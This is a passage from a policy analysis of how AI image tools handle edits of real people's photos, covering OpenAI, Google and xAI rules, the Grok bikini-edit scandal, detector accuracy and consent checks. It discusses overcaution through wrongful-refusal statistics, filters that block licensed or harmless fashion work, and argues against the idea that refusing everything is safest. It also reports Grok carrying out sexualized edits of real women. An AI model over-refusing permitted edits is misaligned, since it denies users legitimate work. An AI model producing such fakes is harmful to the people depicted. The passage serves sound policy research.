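The row on minors covers two different kinds of rule. OpenAI's rule depended on who was in the photo, while Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* restricts who may edit one. Google's rule should stop some teenagers from making fakes of classmates if their accounts show their real ages, but it doesn't stop an adult from editing a child's photo.

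Some consent rules, read literally, ban nearly all edits of real people's photos made without permission. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbade users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without their consent among the kinds of misuse the company looks for. Changing the background of a colleague's portrait without asking would have broken OpenAI's rule and perhaps Google's.

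These rules make more sense as terms of use than as a refusal policy. A user knows whether the colleague agreed, so a company can reasonably require consent and close the accounts of people who don't get it. The tool lacks that information, so its refusals have to be based on something else. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) shows the limits of terms of use, because it also applies to people who run the company's models on their own computers. The company's Stable Diffusion models produced many of the fakes that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan.

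### Why OpenAI began to refuse less

OpenAI used technical measures to try to stop its earlier DALL·E models from generating any picture of a public figure. It dropped that approach in March 2025, when GPT-4o gained image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Adult public figures got the same protection as other people in uploaded photos, and could ask OpenAI not to depict them at all.

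In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, explained that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to count as a public figure, so it let people opt out. That avoids the sorting problem that Fontana and colleagues' annotators could not solve. But she described the opt-out list as open to anyone the models can depict, and a model can draw someone from their name alone only if they are famous. In a comment, one reader asked what "normal" people could do. For the list to protect a woman whose colleague uploads her portrait, she would have to know about it in advance, and the tool would have to compare her face with everyone on it.

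Jang also argued that broad refusals can insult the people they are supposed to protect. The model used to refuse requests like "make this person heavier", which implied that being heavy was offensive. This is a good reason not to ban the edit outright, and a doctor or a novelist might also have a use for it. But the classmate would still be hurt, because other pupils are using the picture to mock her. OpenAI's current ban on shaming minors handles this better because it prohibits the shaming without prohibiting the edit itself. However, a tool can enforce the ban only when the user reveals the purpose. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that people might bully someone with pictures whose meaning only the victim would recognise, and invited people to report them.

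Her most general argument was about the burden of proof. She thought small everyday pleasures, such as memes, should not have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases, especially as nobody sees the good uses that a refusal prevents. This is persuasive for backgrounds and costumes. It is much weaker for undressing people, because Grok's users did exactly that nine months later, and because nobody sees the abuse that a refusal prevents either.

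### X's rule on revealing clothing

The only rules on sexual images in the xAI policy that took effect in January 2025 banned sexualizing children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner" (xAI, 2025). Few people would call a picture of a woman in a bikini pornography, so if that wording was still in force in December 2025, most of the bikini edits that caused the scandal probably didn't break the rules.

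X announced new limits on 14 January 2026, saying it had blocked Grok's account from "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X presumably meant that Grok would no longer put people in bikinis, but the words could also mean that it would not edit photos of people already wearing them, which would prevent a woman from using Grok to sharpen a photo of herself in a bikini.

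X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that was illegal. Applied literally in England, this rule would require a company to block underwear but would probably let it allow bikinis. The written policy was updated later. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found the clause against undressing people in a version it captured on 12 July.

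The announcement probably didn't cause most of the fall in sexualized images, because AI Forensics' figures show that most of the fall had already happened by then. X's earlier limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, according to The New York Times (2026). That alone wouldn't lower the sexualized share unless paying users requested different kinds of images. X may also have started filtering before it announced anything.

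### Evidence behind the rules

X's new limits followed political pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its investigation, and California's attorney general announced another on the day of X's statement. OpenAI also changed its policies for Sora, its video app, in response to concerns from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies (MPR News, 2025). Pressure can reasonably substitute for evidence when it comes from the people in the pictures, but most people don't have agents to complain for them as Hollywood actors do.

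Google's guidelines for Gemini refer to research, user feedback and expert consultation, but don't name any research. OpenAI comes closest to making a claim about evidence in its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, where it reports that it examined how harms arise in actual use, but it published no findings from this work. It now judges its safeguards more by harmful results than by whether a picture matches a forbidden category. It tested its tools for child safety in line with recommendations from Thorn, an outside expert group.

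Terms of use don't normally cite sources, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that the companies ignored the research. The companies also have complaints and usage records that no academic has seen, but outsiders can't check whether those records support, for instance, treating a bikini differently from underwear.

### How often people agree about an edit

A rule can only be applied consistently if people who look at the same edit usually reach the same verdict. Researchers measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

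κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fontana and colleagues had two annotators check whether an AI model had named the right public figure. They agreed on 90.6% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.530. Because most of the names were right, the annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.906 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.53.

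Three annotators also judged whether 200 conversations contained a request for a fake intimate image and whether Grok had carried it out. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.725 for the request and 0.736 for the result. If chance agreement was around 50–55%, two annotators disagreed on roughly one in eight conversations. An AI model had already flagged half the sample, so disagreement would be rarer in ordinary traffic, where most requests are for things like new backgrounds.

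Some of the disagreement was about whether a picture was intimate at all, or more intimate than the original. Fontana and colleagues left annotators to interpret this themselves. A company can reduce such disagreement by writing a definition, as Parliament did. But a rule isn't better at preventing harm just because people apply it more consistently. For example, annotators would agree almost perfectly about whether a garment was a bra or a bikini top, but the difference might not matter to the woman in the picture.

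Judgements of public role were much less reliable, with a kappa of 0.441 and 52% accuracy for the AI model. The annotators most often confused private individuals with content creators and adult performers. If a company protected adult performers less than other people, its tool would therefore sometimes give a private woman less protection because of how she looked in a photo.

### What 58% accuracy means

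The human annotator confirmed 1,526 of the 2,643 conversations that Fontana and colleagues' AI model had flagged, or 58%. The other 1,117 flags were wrong. If the model missed no cases, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the 48,515 conversations that were harmless by the researchers' definition.

In a thousand requests, the model would correctly flag about 30 and wrongly flag about 22. That ratio is much better than Gemini's in Yang and colleagues' tests, where wrongful refusals far outnumbered correct ones.

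The comparison favors the detector, though, because it could check Grok's finished picture against the original, while a tool that has just received a request has no finished picture. OpenAI avoids this problem by also checking each image before the user sees it, which means paying to make some pictures that nobody will receive. The 58% is therefore closer to what a check before delivery might achieve than to what a tool could do with the request alone.

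X's filters had presumably already refused the most blatant requests, so the share of correct flags could be higher for a tool without such filters, which would see more easy cases. But if a second annotator had rejected one in ten of the confirmed cases, only 52% of the flags would have been right.

### Detecting realism, age and fame

Tools can detect realism more easily than a person's public role. OpenAI tested a classifier on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed photorealistic people. The classifier flagged 99% of those images, and 90.5% of all the images it flagged did show photorealistic people. That implies it wrongly flagged about 210 of the other 2,000 or so images, or roughly one in ten.

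The classifier checks only whether a person looks photographed. That is enough for the English and EU tests of realism, but not for the American one, which covers the whole picture. For non-sexual fakes, the main question is often whether people will believe the event happened. A picture of a politician in a clown costume might be an obvious joke in one country but plausible in another where the politician had just visited a circus.

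OpenAI built the classifier mainly to recognise children, because it didn't allow edits of their photos at launch. The classifier correctly identified 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the adults. It rarely failed to detect a person at all, so it must have labelled nearly all the other adults as children. About one adult in five in this test would therefore have been unable to get their photo edited.

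OpenAI deliberately treats people whose age is borderline as children. This is easy to defend for sexual edits, because missing one child is far worse than annoying several adults, but harder to defend for replacing a background, which hurts a child no more than an adult.

Google says its filter for developers has a category for photorealistic celebrities, but recognising a celebrity doesn't show whether they agreed to the edit. A developer whose company had a signed licence to use an artist's likeness complained on Google's forum that the filter for prominent people blocked the work (*Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*). The complaint gives only one side and was about a video tool, but an image tool would have the same difficulty.

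### Wrongful refusals

In March 2025, OpenAI published figures on how often its image system wrongly refused requests. It compared the system with and without refusals by the chat model, which reads each request before the image tool receives it. The other safeguards, which block prompts and finished images, ran in both versions.

| Test | Wrongful refusals, without and with the chat model's refusals | Images that broke the rules, without and with |
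|---|---|---|
| Prompts from outside testers trying to break the rules | 5.9% → 14.4% | 4.5% → 2.9% |
| Erotic content, from the same testers | 8.8% → 11.6% | 2.9% → 2.1% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images, from the same testers | 8.3% → 20.5% | 8.6% → 4.8% |
| Text prompts based on real use | 0.4% → 0.7% | 7.1% → 6.8% |

For violent, abusive and hateful images, the extra layer cut rule-breaking pictures by almost half but more than doubled wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals rose much less for erotic content, probably because a request for nudity is less ambiguous than a request to show a wound.

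The last row suggests that ordinary users rarely had a harmless request refused. At 0.7%, a tool would refuse about 7 of 970 harmless requests. But this test used only text prompts, and editing a photo of a real person is riskier than generating a picture with no real person in it.

In these tests, "wrongful" means contrary to OpenAI's own rules, as judged by an automated grader. While the company banned edits of children's photos, refusing to brighten a parent's picture of their daughter's birthday counted as correct. The figures measure how faithfully the system applied the policy, not whether the policy was too strict.

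The September 2026 system card does not include a wrongful-refusal rate. OpenAI tested prompts designed to produce forbidden images and reported how often such images got through, which was 1.09% overall for its main model and 0.52% for sexual content. The sexual-content figure matches one image in 193 prompts, which would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 3%. The previous version let four through, and OpenAI notes that none of the improvements on this measure was statistically significant. OpenAI has since released version 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety*.

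A tool that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that measures only missed abuse. Jang quoted a colleague making the same point: "the safest model is the one that refuses everything". If a company publishes only its missed-abuse rate, the public can't tell whether it reduced abuse by recognising it better or by refusing more requests.

Outside evidence on how reliably tools apply their rules is scarce. Yang and colleagues' fixed instructions are useful for comparing tools but don't resemble what people normally ask for. The rest of the evidence is mostly complaints. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum about the image model of that name, a user reported that the safety filter was blocking fashion images with no sexual content, and asked Google to return to its settings from before 20 January. The user accepted strict rules for minors and for abusive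 images of celebrities, but objected that blanket limits penalised ordinary customers for rare abuse. One complaint can't show how many fashion images the filter blocked, or whether other people would have considered them sexual.

Companies also limit what researchers can find out. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2025, and X declined. OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing", which could discourage independent tests of how often its tools wrongly refuse requests.

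### Refusals that fall on women

Women could be the main victims of both missed abuse and wrongly refused edits. Most fakes show women, and a nudity detector that treats women's bodies as more sexual than men's would block more harmless edits of their photos.

Part of this difference comes from the rules, since legal definitions of intimate images often cover a woman's bare chest but not a man's. A tool that followed such a definition perfectly would remove a man's shirt in a photo but refuse to remove a woman's. This may be justified because a fake topless photo usually harms a woman more than a man. But the rule could also block a patient who wants to see how her chest might look after breast surgery.

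A detector can add its own errors, for example by mistaking a sports bra for lingerie. If a tool wrongly refused 2% of harmless edits to men's photos and 6% of those to women's, then out of 970 harmless requests split evenly between the two, it would wrongly refuse about 10 edits of men and 29 of women. Women's photos would account for about three-quarters of the mistakes, but the overall error rate of 4% would not show this imbalance.

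OpenAI's published results don't separate photos of women from photos of men, or show whether the adults its classifier mistook for children were mostly women or mostly from particular ethnic groups. The company could check for such differences by testing its system on matched pairs, such as a man and a woman in the same pose at the same swimming pool, with the same request to brighten the photo. Women who wear headscarves would need a separate test, because a detector trained to look for bare skin would be unlikely to flag an edit that exposes their hair.

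### Asking, and delivering something safer

A tool can carry out part of a request instead of refusing all of it. In the September tests, OpenAI's main model responded to 72.9% of the prompts designed to produce abusive images with a picture that its grader considered safe, and the system blocked most of the rest. For sexual prompts, it made a safe picture 10.4% of the time and blocked 89.1%. If someone asks for a colleague's portrait with a beach background and an open shirt, the tool can usefully supply just the beach. It should tell the user what it left out, because otherwise a user with an innocent reason won't know what went wrong.

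Under OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could make videos from photos of friends and family if they first attested that those people had consented. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates this policy to 23 March 2026. OpenAI had been more cautious at first. It told American senators in a letter that when Sora launched, only a small group could upload pictures of people while the company watched for misuse.

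If Grok had asked a question whenever Fontana and colleagues' detector raised a flag, it would have interrupted about 5% of image conversations. The people who made the 1,117 harmless requests would have had to answer a question instead of losing their edit. Malicious users could lie, so the abuse might continue largely unchanged.

Asking users whether the person in the photo consented can be useful even when they lie. A false answer gives the company grounds to close the account, and under English law it would make it hard for a defendant to argue that they reasonably believed the person had consented. Some people may also give up rather than falsely state that an ex-partner consented. Nobody has published figures on how many do. A company could find out by showing the question to a random half of the users whose requests it flagged and comparing how many in each half went ahead.

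Asking the user is therefore best for edits that are probably harmless and would not do too much damage if the tool misjudged them. Removing a headscarf might qualify when the user says the photo is of herself, but the case is difficult because a false answer could badly harm a woman who never shows her hair.

### Verified consent

Google already lets people who believe that another user altered their likeness with Gemini submit the picture and take a selfie, which it uses to verify that they are the person shown (Google). If it upholds the complaint, it may restrict the other user's account. The procedure doesn't remove the picture from the internet, and it excludes anyone under 18, so a schoolgirl can't use it against a classmate. People also can't use it unless they know about the picture and have a copy.

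The same kind of check could run before an edit. A woman who wanted to see herself in a bikini could take a selfie, and the tool would confirm that she was the person in the photo. This would distinguish her request from a stranger's request to edit the same photo, which the tool can't do from the instruction alone. If the photo showed somebody else, that person would have to complete the check. Business customers could submit contracts instead, and the developer with the signed licence would presumably have been happy to send it to Google.

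The main drawback of face checks is the loss of privacy. Many people won't want to give a company a scan of their face to try on a swimsuit, and requiring a scan to change the background of a group photo would be absurd. A company could limit the check to sexual edits, where the EU already expects a reliable record of consent from anyone who distributes a tool intended for making intimate images. Even then, a violent partner could force someone to take the selfie. The Bangladeshi woman whose ex-boyfriend sent their AI videos to her husband had agreed to make them, so a face check would not have prevented the abuse.

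X has a simpler option. Grok's users mostly make requests under other people's posts, so X can tell which account posted the photo and could ask its owner before Grok edits it. The teenagers who asked to appear as ballerinas could have approved their own request and refused everyone else's. This would take one notification and would help many private people and content creators, though it wouldn't protect a celebrity whose picture a fan had posted.

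### Limits on posting, and labels

Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check whether an edit sexualizes a real person before publishing it. A milder measure would be to send the result privately to the requester, so that publishing it would require a separate decision. That would have kept some women from finding the picture under their own post. Users could still share the file, though, and the measure would not hinder people who make fakes in private groups.

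X charged for the feature instead, saying this would prevent anonymous users from abusing it. Payment makes users easier to trace, but every case that Fontana and colleagues collected dates from after the change. They cite an audit's argument that X had made money from the feature without dealing with the underlying risk.

OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, to its pictures and embeds SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in the images themselves. These labels can help an investigator trace a fake to a tool, though The Intercept got contradictory results when it checked the White House photo for SynthID. They don't help a pupil who sees a fake in a group chat and has no reason to test it.

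Visible labels, like those on Sora's videos, reach ordinary viewers, but Kugler and Pace's results suggest that labeling could replace refusing a request only for non-sexual edits. If someone sent a labeled fake nude of an ex-partner to the ex-partner's colleagues, they would know the body wasn't real but would still have seen the image.
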